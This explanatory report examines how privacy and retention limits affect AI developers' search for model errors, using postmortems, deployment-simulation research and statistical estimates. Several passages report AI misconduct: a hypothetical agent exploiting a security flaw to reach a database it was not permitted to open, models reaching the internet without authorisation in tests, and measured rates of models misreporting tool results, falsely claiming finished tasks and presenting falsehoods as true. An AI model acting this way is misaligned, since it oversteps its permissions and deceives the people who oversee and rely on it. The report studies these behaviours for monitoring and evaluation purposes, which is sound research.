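Both systems look for misuse and for agents that go beyond their instructions, so neither would flag a hospital summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy.

The stored records could still help a customer that finds a mistake on its own. If the law firm with the fabricated citation had used Fable 5 with EFS, it should still have had the prompt and answer in its own storage three weeks later, and could have sent them to Anthropic. With ZDR and PSP, the firm would have a record only if the sampling policy had picked that exchange, because a misuse classifier isn't designed to refer fabricated citations. Gogia warned that PSP isn't meant to be a company's forensic record.

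Moving storage to the customer probably does little to reduce Anthropic's ability to find wrong answers in ordinary work. Under the 30-day rule, staff could read content mainly through a controlled path after a flag, so they were unlikely to find many such errors. Anthropic could have built an automated check for wrong answers in the stored content, but it introduced the rule for safety monitoring and said it didn't want the data for training.

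The new systems could probably run such a check too. A program in the customer's account could compare summaries with the notes in the prompt and report only the number of unsupported claims. PSP's random sample would be better for this than the flagged exchanges because it would include ordinary work. But customers agreed to software that looks for serious misuse, and some would object if it also assessed their employees' documents.

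Restrictions on use also make it harder to improve the monitoring. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't use content under EFS to train models or classifiers. Suppose a chemical company gets 40 alerts in a month and its staff find that 38 were false alarms about routine safety work. Unless the company tells Anthropic, the classifier will keep making the same mistake. Anthropic is even less likely to learn of missed attacks, since they don't produce a Safety Case.

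Agents that overstep are the one kind of model failure that these systems are built to catch, and the developer most needs the details in these cases. For example, an agent asked for a sales figure might find that it lacks permission to open the database and use a security flaw to get in. The company's staff would receive a Safety Case, read the transcript and fix the flaw. To train the next model not to do this, Anthropic would want to know how the company had worded the task and what the agent had tried first. The transcript contains those details, but it also describes how to break into the company's database, so the company has good reason not to share it.

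## How limited access affects the search for errors

In August and early September 2025, faults in Anthropic's own systems made some of Claude's answers worse, and the company's engineers took weeks to find the causes. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic gave several reasons for the delay, including its privacy rules, which restricted access to conversations with Claude.

### Three faults at once

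The largest fault was a routing error. On 5 August, Anthropic's systems began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change sent many more to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

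After one message went to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too, so some users got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU chips. Claude then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that almost never belong in the text. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

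The remaining fault was the hardest to diagnose. It was in a compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. Claude writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks at random from the most likely ones, whose probabilities add up to 99% or more. To find these quickly on TPUs, Anthropic used an approximate method that was supposed to make errors only with very unlikely tokens. The compiler bug sometimes made this method drop the most likely token.

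A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden this bug. In late August 2025, engineers removed the workaround after rewriting the code, because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic confirmed that the bug then affected Claude Haiku 3.5, and thinks it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August, after complaints had continued to grow. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic said it had resolved two faults by 9 September and thanked users for detailed reports that helped isolate them. It closed the incident on 17 September.

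### How much the privacy controls mattered

Before a change reaches everyone, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers spot-check it, and releases it to a small group. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, such as one wrong word, and can still pass the test.

Engineers needed examples to investigate the complaints, but Anthropic's internal controls limit when they can open a conversation, especially one the user hasn't submitted as feedback. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's admission that this "prevents engineers from examining the problematic interactions needed to identify or reproduce bugs".

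Anthropic put more weight on other causes. It said it had relied too much on noisy evaluations and had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes to its systems. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to the load-balancing change made that day. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports together didn't suggest any single cause.

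Reading conversations would have helped more with some faults than with others. For the routing error, engineers mainly needed to know each request's length and which server had handled it, both of which are metadata. Anthropic later found that the error had affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's cloud. It presumably took these figures from routing records rather than conversations.

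Software can find stray Thai characters in an English answer without showing the answer to anyone, and Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Reading failed answers might have helped engineers notice the compiler bug sooner, but would have been less useful for reproducing it, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The result could even depend on whether debugging tools were on.

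The privacy controls probably made the investigation longer, but they don't explain how three faults got past Anthropic's tests. The company didn't estimate how much time the controls added. It also had some interest in mentioning them, since protecting users' privacy is a more flattering explanation than inadequate testing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quoted outside engineers who pointed to other difficulties. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind stressed how hard it is to serve a model on three kinds of hardware, and Mike Hearn was struck by an apparent absence of unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for each part of a program.

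Anthropic's remedies also suggest that limited access wasn't the main problem. The company promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on the systems that serve real users, and better tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy. It did not promise engineers wider access to conversations, though it may have decided that this would reduce users' privacy too much.

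The obstacle was restrictions on reading conversations, not a lack of stored data. Anthropic deployed the routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the error began, so an ordinary 30-day log would have covered almost the whole episode. A customer with zero data retention (ZDR) would have left no such log, but still benefited from other people's complaints because the faults didn't depend on who sent the request.

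If a model misreads a type of clause that occurs only in reinsurance contracts, there may be no hobbyist who encounters the error and reports it.

### The decline of Claude Code in 2026

Claude Code got worse for some users in March and April 2026, and limited access doesn't appear to have played any part. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the decline to three changes in the product:

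- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude does before it answers, because long waits made the program look frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results in return for much shorter waits. Users disliked the trade, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.
- On 26 March, Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break, by deleting Claude's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, the program deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working but increasingly forgot why it had chosen its approach. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
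- On 16 April, Anthropic told Claude to keep its messages within strict word limits. This made its code worse, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days later.

Internal use didn't reveal the forgetting bug because it affected only sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated experiment and a display change made it harder to reproduce. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated tests. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. The word limits passed several weeks of testing before a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop in quality. InfoQ (2026) also noted that Anthropic's staff were using different versions of the program from the public.

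Anthropic doesn't mention privacy or missing records among these causes. It can follow a user's work more closely in Claude Code than in its other products, from the beginning of a session to the end. Even so, it started to investigate complaints in early March and didn't completely fix the problem until 20 April. By then, according to Fortune (2026), several users had cancelled their subscriptions and some felt the company had been denying a real problem. Anthropic had tested a different version of its product than the one it sold, and better access to conversations would not have prevented that.

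Conversations that users chose to share did help. Anthropic credits the solution to people who posted reproducible examples online or used the "/feedback" command, which sends it the whole conversation, including code. Businesses are less likely to do this. According to Anthropic's documentation, in May 2026 the command and automatic error reports were both off by default for anyone who used Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, Google's cloud or Microsoft Foundry. Other users may also be asked, after rating a session, whether Anthropic can look at the transcript, but organisations with ZDR never see this question.

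Customers can investigate for themselves, because Claude Code keeps transcripts on the user's machine for 30 days by default. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before studying it. InfoQ found that the symptoms she reported closely matched the postmortem, though the postmortem doesn't confirm everything in her analysis.

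### What studies of business use leave out

Anthropic found two of the 2025 faults within days of each other because it received many complaints. To find errors that nobody complains about, it would have to study how people use the model, and it can study only fragments of business traffic.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending an email. The company could not reliably tell which requests belonged to the same task, so it had to assess each action separately, using whatever context came with it.

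If a developer can't see which actions belong to the same task, it can't turn an error rate for actions into one for tasks. Suppose customers' agents carry out 100 tasks of 50 actions each, and 1% of the actions, or 50 in total, are wrong. Those 50 could all be in one task or spread across 50 tasks, so the share of tasks with a mistake could be anything from 1% to 50%. The agents might also have corrected some of the mistakes a few steps later.

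Anthropic couldn't see what happened after Claude took an action. It could not tell whether financial trades that Claude ordered went through, and it believes that many apparent data thefts were really security tests. An agent that seems to work alone may have a person checking its results in another part of the customer's system. Claude classified 73% of the tool calls as involving a person in some way, but when Anthropic checked such classifications by hand, it found that some wrongly reported a person's involvement. For privacy reasons, staff couldn't read the customers' data to correct the figure. The analysis also left out tasks that only a few customers perform, again to protect privacy, as Clio does with small clusters.

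For someone looking for output errors, the missing sequence of requests is probably the worst of these losses. One of the riskier groups of actions in the study was agents retrieving patients' medical records for users. If an agent opened the wrong record, the error might become clear only when the user objected, and Anthropic would receive that objection as a separate request.

Claude Code transcripts don't always show whether the user succeeded. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, and a model read each transcript to judge success. The strictest measure also required hard evidence, such as code that passed its tests. People in software jobs met it in about 30% of sessions and everyone else in about 26%. Many of the remaining sessions contained no proof either way, so they can't all be counted as failures.

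The measure also depends on how people talk to Claude. Managers scored slightly higher than software engineers in sessions that produced code, perhaps because managers are more likely to say when they get what they asked for. Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone later used the code or threw it away. It also left out Claude Code sessions that run without a person there to notice mistakes, though it describes these sessions as a substantial share of activity.

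A bigger dataset can still leave these gaps. *State of AI* (2026) drew on 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models. Its data didn't include enterprise use, models that companies run on their own machines, or closed internal systems.

### Debugging with and without the conversation

No published study appears to compare how many errors a developer finds with and without zero data retention. The closest thing is practical advice from Cursor, which makes a coding tool built on various developers' models. According to Cursor's *Reporting a bug*, its support staff can look up any request by its ID, but what they see depends on the user's privacy setting.

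| | Privacy Mode | Share Data |
|---|---|---|
| Model used | Yes | Yes |
| Conversation with the agent | No | Yes |
| Failed tool calls | Only whether any failed | Which ones failed, with details |
| Instructions and project information given to the agent | No | Yes |

When a user has Privacy Mode on, Cursor's staff can often solve connection problems but struggle to understand why an agent behaved strangely. Changing the setting afterwards doesn't reveal the original request, so Cursor asks users to switch on Share Data and reproduce the problem. This works for faults that recur reliably, but it would have worked badly for Claude's compiler bug, which didn't.

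This agrees with the evidence from 2025, in which metadata was most useful for the routing error. But Cursor does not say how many problems its staff solve under each setting, or how long they take.

Simply counting errors could also mislead a developer. Banks and law firms with ZDR give the model different work from other customers, and their staff may correct its mistakes without reporting them. If a developer found half as many errors per million requests in ZDR traffic, the model might have done better there, or the developer might have missed half of the errors. A fair comparison would need similar customers doing similar work, with someone independent checking a random sample of answers from both groups.

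### How wrong an estimate could be

Without such a comparison, one can still calculate how far a developer's estimate of its error rate could be from the true rate. The rest of this section uses invented inputs to illustrate the method, because developers haven't published the real ones.

Suppose a developer can examine 60% of its traffic and finds errors in 1% of that part. Let v be the visible share, s the error rate in it and u the error rate in the rest. The overall rate, R, is

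R = v × s + (1 − v) × u.

If the unseen traffic contains no errors, the overall error rate R is 0.6 × 1% = 0.6%. If every unseen answer is wrong, R is 0.6% + 40% = 40.6%. Without further assumptions, the developer can only say that R is between these two figures.

Nobody believes the upper figure, since customers who got nothing but wrong answers would leave. But to rule it out, the developer has to assume something about traffic it hasn't examined. If it assumes that the unseen error rate is at most k times the visible one, the ceiling becomes

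s × (v + k × (1 − v)).

With k = 5, the overall error rate is 1% × (0.6 + 5 × 0.4) = 2.6%. The table repeats the calculation for other visible shares, keeping the error rate in the visible part at 1%.

| Share of traffic the developer can examine | Possible overall error rate | Ceiling if the unseen rate is at most five times the visible one |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3% to 70.3% | 3.8% |
| 60% | 0.6% to 40.6% | 2.6% |
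| 90% | 0.9% to 10.9% | 1.4% |
| 99% | 0.99% to 1.99% | 1.04% |

The factor of five is a guess, and the unseen rate may not be higher. Companies with ZDR may give the model harder work, such as comparing two 200-page contracts. But they may also write better instructions than the average person and supply reliable documents.

The uncertainty comes entirely from the 40% of traffic the developer can't see, so examining more of the visible traffic doesn't reduce it. A small sample of the unseen traffic would reduce it a great deal. If customers let someone check 300 unseen answers picked at random, and 9 were wrong, the unseen error rate would probably be between about 1% and 6%. The overall rate would then be between about 1% and 3%, which is almost as good as the ceiling the developer previously had to assume.

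A developer can measure its model's overall error rate precisely and still miss a serious problem in a small part of the traffic. If hospitals sent 1% of all requests and the model got a fifth of those wrong, those errors would add only 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate. To detect the problem, the developer would need a separate estimate for hospitals, whose records are among the hardest for it to get.

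### How many answers a reviewer must check

A developer may want to show that a dangerous error is rare, for example that its model recommends a lethal dose less than once in 10,000 answers about medicines. If reviewers check n randomly chosen answers and the true error rate is p, the chance that they find no errors is

(1 − p)^n.

To rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, the developer needs enough answers to bring that chance down to 5%. Solving for n gives

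n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the reviewers must check about 30,000 answers and find nothing wrong.

At five minutes per answer, reviewers with medical training would need 2,500 hours to check 30,000 answers, which is well over a year of full-time work for one person. If they noticed only half of the dangerous doses, they would need to check 60,000 answers. If they found one dangerous dose among the first 30,000 answers, they could rule out only rates above about 1 in 6,300.

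A model could do the first reading much faster, but people would still need to open the conversations it flagged. The 30,000 answers must also be reasonably independent, because requests from a pharmacy's software about the same ten drugs provide much less evidence than the same number of unrelated requests.

The result applies only to the traffic the developer sampled. If it found no errors in 30,000 answers to consumers, it still could not draw firm conclusions about a hospital whose software sends the model long medication lists. If the developer again saw 60% of the traffic and assumed that the error rate in the rest was at most five times the limit it had established, it could rule out overall error rates above about 1 in 3,800, instead of 1 in 10,000.

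Short storage can also make the sample too small. A hospital that generates 200 summaries a day needs 150 days to produce 30,000. A 30-day log holds only 6,000, enough to rule out error rates above 1 in 2,000. The developer could have reviewers check summaries as they arrive and keep a running total, but the developer would have to start before anybody suspected a problem.

### When the error surfaces after the record has gone

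Some errors take much longer to discover than others. A programmer may see within seconds that code doesn't run. But a wrong statement in a contract may do no harm until the parties have a dispute, and an opposing lawyer took three weeks to expose the fabricated citation in the earlier example.

Suppose that half of all errors surface within 90 days, and that they surface at a constant rate, meaning that an error nobody has noticed yet is equally likely to surface on any given day, however old it is. The share that has surfaced after t days is then

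1 − 2^(−t/90).

A 30-day log would still contain the original exchange for about 21% of errors by the time anyone knew to look for it. If the developer took another week to act on a complaint, the share would fall to about 16%.

The effect of limited access depends heavily on how fast errors surface, as the table shows for three storage periods. Google stores Gemini chats for three days when Keep Activity is off.

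| Time for half of errors to surface | Record still exists with 3 days' storage | With 30 days' storage | With 180 days' storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 26% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 90 days | 2% | 21% | 75% |
| 365 days | 1% | 6% | 29% |

Errors probably do not surface at a constant rate. Many probably surface within hours, when somebody first uses the answer, while others remain hidden until an audit, a lawsuit or a death. A 30-day log would still exist when most of the obvious errors surfaced, but would often be gone by the time the hidden ones did, so an average across all errors would not describe either kind accurately.

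An expired record matters less if the fault keeps occurring. Anthropic didn't need the first misrouted request of 5 August 2025 to find the routing error, because new examples appeared every hour as people used Claude. Late discovery does the most damage when an error is rare, or when the developer has already replaced the model and needs to know whether the new one has the same fault.

Keeping transcripts for months helped Anthropic in 2026, when it searched for cybersecurity tests in which its models had reached the open internet without authorisation. A misconfiguration had connected the models, although Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that one of the four cases dated from January and that the company didn't find it until August. Under a 30-day limit, Anthropic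 would have deleted that transcript by early March. No privacy agreement had required Anthropic to delete the transcripts, because they came from tests rather than customers' conversations.

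## Learning about errors from volunteered, public and customer-run data

A developer that is not allowed to read customers' content can learn about the wrong answers in it only from people who agree to share their records or from a substitute for those records. Both exist, but they mostly supply everyday chat and programming, with little medicine, law or banking.

### Records that businesses volunteer

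OpenAI doesn't train on business data by default, but it invites businesses to share some. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes the settings that the owner of an API account can switch on:

- Staff can press a thumbs-down button in the Playground, a web page for trying out prompts, and send OpenAI the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files.
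- The business can share its evaluations (sets of test questions) and the data it uses to fine-tune models. OpenAI runs up to seven shared evaluations a week for free.
- The business can share everything its software sends and receives in chosen projects. In return, OpenAI gives some organisations free tokens.

OpenAI began offering the free tokens in December 2024 and originally planned to end the offer the following February. It was still running in September 2026, when eligible accounts in the higher usage tiers could get up to a million tokens a day on the larger models and ten million on the smaller ones. At 5,000 tokens per request, a million tokens would cover 200 requests a day. That might be all of a start-up's traffic, but the saving would be negligible for a bank. The free tokens also don't cover tool use, so they give businesses little reason to share what their agents do.

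Under Google's Contributor Tier, customers pay up to 50% less for certain models, including Gemini 4 Argon, if they let Google use the data to improve its products, according to Google's *Data logging and sharing*. Customers can also pick individual exchanges from their own logs, rate them, add comments and share them as a dataset, which Google's human reviewers may read. Sharing a dataset is a better way to report errors than joining the Contributor Tier, because the customer can choose the exchanges that went wrong and explain why. Google deletes ordinary logs after at most 55 days by default, but sets no time limit for datasets.

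Anthropic's Development Partner Program covers only programming. Businesses that join let Anthropic train on their Claude Code sessions and keep them for up to two years, according to Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program*. Participation covers everyone in the organisation, and Anthropic notifies them. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Data policies* limited the programme to Anthropic's own API, which excluded customers on Amazon's and Google's clouds.

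These terms exclude most specialised work. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts shared data from accounts with zero data retention (ZDR), and OpenAI doesn't let Enterprise customers share their inputs and outputs. OpenAI and Google also ask businesses not to share anything sensitive or confidential, so a hospital that sent in a faulty patient summary would break the programme's rules. The remaining data presumably comes mostly from small software companies. It is useful for finding errors in code, since the AI developer gets the whole exchange and can often run the code to check it.

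OpenAI also uses consumers' complaints to test new models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI has a new model answer the same questions, then measures how often it makes any factual error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. OpenAI can reuse the same complaints to test each later model, but it warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal use. The set also includes only conversations in which a user noticed an error.

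### Replaying real conversations before a release

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described "production evaluations", which test a new model on real conversations that people had with an old one. They now call the method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent, de-identified ChatGPT conversations. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
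2. The unreleased model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model counts the known kinds.
4. After the release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, so that the researchers can compare the forecast with what happened.

The researchers used this method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways. The table gives the results per 100,000 answers for five of the behaviours closest to output errors.

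| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting as true something its own reasoning indicates is false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Hiding uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Claiming to have finished a task when it hadn't | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

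The forecast for tool results correctly predicted that the rate would roughly triple. The forecast for invented facts predicted that the rate would halve, but it rose. The forecast for the calculator trick was about 21 times too low.

For banned content, such as hate speech, the simulation was better than OpenAI's usual tests at predicting whether the rate would rise or fall. It was right in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, while tests built from deliberately difficult prompts were right in 7. But over all 20 behaviours, it was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2.

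OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), leaves out that last result. It reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5 and were more accurate than the old rates where a rate changed a lot. The second claim is true, but a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change a lot.

The researchers registered a set of forecasts before the release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and replaced the forecasts in April, after the release but before looking at the real rates. This protects against choosing the forecasts to fit the results, but OpenAI couldn't have used the April versions to decide whether to release the model.

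The method may improve, because the largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the live service. Williams and colleagues estimate that without those differences, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause.

A more serious limit for anyone interested in output errors is that none of the graders' 20 categories covers an honest mistake, such as confidently giving a wrong dose. OpenAI could add a category for ordinary factual mistakes, but the grader would then need a reliable source of facts.

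The sample also leaves out most professional use. It includes only ChatGPT users who allow training, and excludes Temporary Chats, Enterprise accounts, the API and Codex. For technical reasons, it also excludes every conversation with an attached file, so it misses many conversations in which a lawyer wants a contract checked or a patient wants a scan report explained.

OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million would have less than a 10% chance of containing a case of it.

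### Replaying the work of agents

Agent sessions are harder to replay because the files and websites the agent acted on have since changed, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI's researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave that model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some services.

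To check how realistic the simulated sessions were, they showed a third model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The model picked the simulated session 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Without the extra material, it picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.

This research used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company repeated the research with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer's staff are convenient volunteers because their employer already has the records. But they are unusually good at using the product, and OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about risks inside the company.

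### Public chats

Outside researchers, who can't use OpenAI's private conversations, can replay public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and its users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three GPT-5 models. Forecasts from the replays were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

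That is a respectable result for chats that were two or three years old. They also revealed a fault that didn't exist when people wrote them. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator about as often on WildChat as in real use. Outsiders also lost little accuracy by not seeing the model's private reasoning. For misaligned behaviour, hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, which could be due to chance.

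Errors with WildChat data were about 37 times larger for six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents than for the others. A few extreme misses may account for much of that figure. But the six include inventing facts, hiding uncertainty and misreporting tool results, so public data was weakest on the behaviours most relevant to output errors.

WildChat's contents partly explain this. About two thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. People who agree to publish their chats are also unlikely to paste in a client's contract or a friend's diagnosis.

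### Tests that the customer runs

A hospital can avoid sharing its records by doing the testing itself. It chooses past cases, has the model answer them, marks the answers against the full record and tells the developer only the score. OpenAI's evaluation service stores a copy of the data even if the hospital has zero data retention (ZDR), but the hospital can instead send the questions through a ZDR-eligible endpoint and mark the answers on its own machines.

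The US Department of War and its cloud providers already do something similar when they test new versions of Claude Gov and pass feedback to Anthropic. In medicine, the Stanford evaluation of ChatEHR counted the unsupported claims in each summary, an example of what a hospital can measure with its own records.

A developer that received only Stanford's averages would learn that there was a problem, and that the model misstated the record more often than it invented things. It wouldn't learn whether the model had confused two dates, misread an abbreviation or received only half of the record because the hospital's software had split it badly. Each needs a different fix, and the hospital would have to make the last one.

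Scores are most useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same questions, especially if the customer reports how the mistakes overlap. A hospital might find that the old version got 40 of 1,000 questions wrong and the new one 30. Totals that small could easily differ by ten through luck. But the hospital could add that both versions failed on 28 questions, only the old one failed on 12, and only the new one failed on 2. If the two versions were equally good, each of those 14 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would be

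2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 2^14 ≈ 1.3%.

The developer could then be fairly confident that the new version was better for this hospital, without seeing any patient's notes. It would still want to read the two questions that only the new version got wrong.

The marking method can also distort a score. HealthBench, a public test of answers to health questions, awards points for meeting a list of criteria, so a longer answer has more chances to earn them. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 58.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol 55.6, but Terra's answers were about 30% longer. After OpenAI adjusted for length, both models scored 57.0. If a hospital used similar marking and sent back only the raw scores, the developer might choose a model just because its answers were longer.

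Customers can make scores more informative by breaking them down by type of question, but scores for small groups can reveal information about individuals. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration. A table of errors by ward, drug and week could expose a patient in the same way.

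One advantage of these tests over shared data is that the developer can't train on questions it has never received, so a good score is less likely to mean that the model has memorised the answers. The main drawback is the work of marking, since somebody at the hospital has to know the right answer. The hospital will also tend to test for mistakes it has already thought of.

### Synthetic records and Apple's method

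Developers can also invent records that resemble the real ones. In the study of simulated primary-care records, an AI summary gave a plausible but false reason for a change in diabetes medication, which shows that invented records can reveal a model's weaknesses. Because nobody's privacy is at stake, the developer can read everything and share it with outside experts. However, it is hard to know whether the invented records are realistic.

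In April 2025, Apple described a way to improve, without collecting real emails, the invented ones it uses for features such as email summaries. Apple generates many emails on various subjects, such as an invitation to play tennis. It converts each into a list of numbers that represents properties such as language, topic and length, and sends these lists to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares the lists with a few of its owner's recent emails and picks the closest match.

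Users' real emails never leave their devices. Apple uses differential privacy, so it learns which invented emails devices choose most often but not which one any particular device chose. It can then write variations on the popular ones, for example by replacing tennis with football, and repeat the process.

The noise hides rare matches. In a simplified example with invented numbers, 100,000 devices choose among 1,000 synthetic emails, and each device reports its true choice half of the time and a random one otherwise. An email that nobody's messages resemble would still get about 50 reports. One that is the true match for 1,000 devices would get about 550 and stand out clearly, but one that is the true match for only 10 would get about 55, which Apple couldn't distinguish from chance.

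Apple learns from this method what people's emails are like, but not where its summaries go wrong. To find errors, it has to summarise the invented emails and check the results, which is fairly easy because it has the full text. However, the invented emails reflect what is common among the people who share analytics. A device also has to choose the closest match even when nothing is close, so an unusual email about a kidney transplant might count as a vote for one about a dentist's appointment.

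Hospitals could use the same approach to make invented patient notes more realistic. But a single hospital has far fewer patients than Apple has users, so the same amount of noise would hide more of what is distinctive about its records. The invented notes might also leave out the old medication lists, contradictory entries and sentences copied from the wrong visit that real records contain, and these may be what makes a model fail.

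Statistics from private aggregation, such as Clio's, could help developers decide which records to invent. If they showed that many people ask about combining blood thinners with painkillers, a developer could have pharmacists write 500 such questions with correct answers. But Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers used only consumer accounts, so statistics like these would mostly cover the medical questions patients ask and show much less about what their doctors do.

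### Can consumer chats stand in for professional work?

Developers might try to correct for missing professional use by giving more weight to the consumer chats that resemble it. If 0.1% of consumer chats involve checking a contract, a sample of 200,000, about the number OpenAI used for each of its three earlier GPT-5 models, would contain 200 such chats. If reviewers found no serious mistakes in any of them, they could rule out only error rates above about 1.5%, by the rule of three. Giving those chats 50 times the weight wouldn't lower that limit, because there would still be only 200 of them.

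Consumers and businesses also use models for different work. One person might ask ChatGPT about a clause in their lease, while a law firm might compare two 200-page agreements. OpenAI's replay would have left out both tasks if the documents came as attachments.

Volunteered records and replayed conversations are probably good enough to find most of the common faults in how models handle everyday questions and programming. For medicine, law and banking, customer-run tests are by far the best of these methods, because only they use the real work. Cases invented by specialists are second best, and could reveal more than a very large number of consumer chats.

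Businesses currently have an incentive to hand over their test data, because OpenAI gives free evaluation runs to those that do. ZDR customers can't take part. A developer could also offer free runs to a hospital that keeps its questions and sends back only the scores. The runs would cost the developer little compared with the cost of the doctors' time spent marking the answers.

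## The case for and against giving developers more access

When a hospital tests a model on its own past cases, it mostly finds the kinds of mistakes that someone there expected. Other mistakes appear only in ordinary use, where they are rare and often emerge late. These are the main reason to give developers more access.

### Comparing cases across customers

Suppose a model leaves a blood thinner out of one summary in 100,000, and 200 hospitals each generate 200 summaries a day. Each hospital would produce 73,000 summaries a year, with an average of 0.73 omissions. It would have about a 17% chance of two or more omissions in a year, so most hospitals would have no second case to compare, and a hospital with a single case might attribute it to chance. Together, the hospitals would have about 146 cases a year. Even if staff noticed only one in ten, a developer that heard about every case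 they noticed would learn of about 15 a year.

With 15 full prompts, the developer could look for something they had in common, such as an unusual brand name for the drug. No single hospital could find this pattern in its own logs. The developer would also need old prompts, because the cases would arrive about a month apart. A 30-day log would hold only one or two at a time, unless the developer saved each prompt when the complaint came in.

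Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have both made this kind of argument about misuse. But Anthropic promised to use the prompts it stores under its 30-day rule only for safety, according to Forrester, so the rule wouldn't obviously help anyone find the missing blood thinners.

### Would staff recognise the mistake?

If one summary in 100,000 has an omission, a reviewer opening summaries at random would have to read 100,000 on average to find one. Staff therefore need a complaint or an automated check to know where to look.

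Developers who can read a conversation will find some mistakes easier to recognize than others. They can easily check whether a legal case was invented. If the case is real but doesn't support the argument, they need a lawyer who knows that area of law, and two good lawyers may disagree. A missing allergy or a wrong diagnosis may not look like a mistake if the prompt left out the relevant facts.

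A developer could hire doctors and lawyers as reviewers, or have a model do the first reading. But experts still wouldn't have the missing facts, and if they see the model's answer first, they may agree with it too readily, as the radiologists did in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment. Reviewers could reduce this bias by answering the question themselves before looking at the model's answer, but that would take longer.

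More access would help developers most with mistakes that are visible in the conversation and that someone has already reported. When a doctor uses a model to help with a diagnosis, the developer would often learn more about whether the model was right from one line reporting the biopsy result than from all of the doctor's chats with it.

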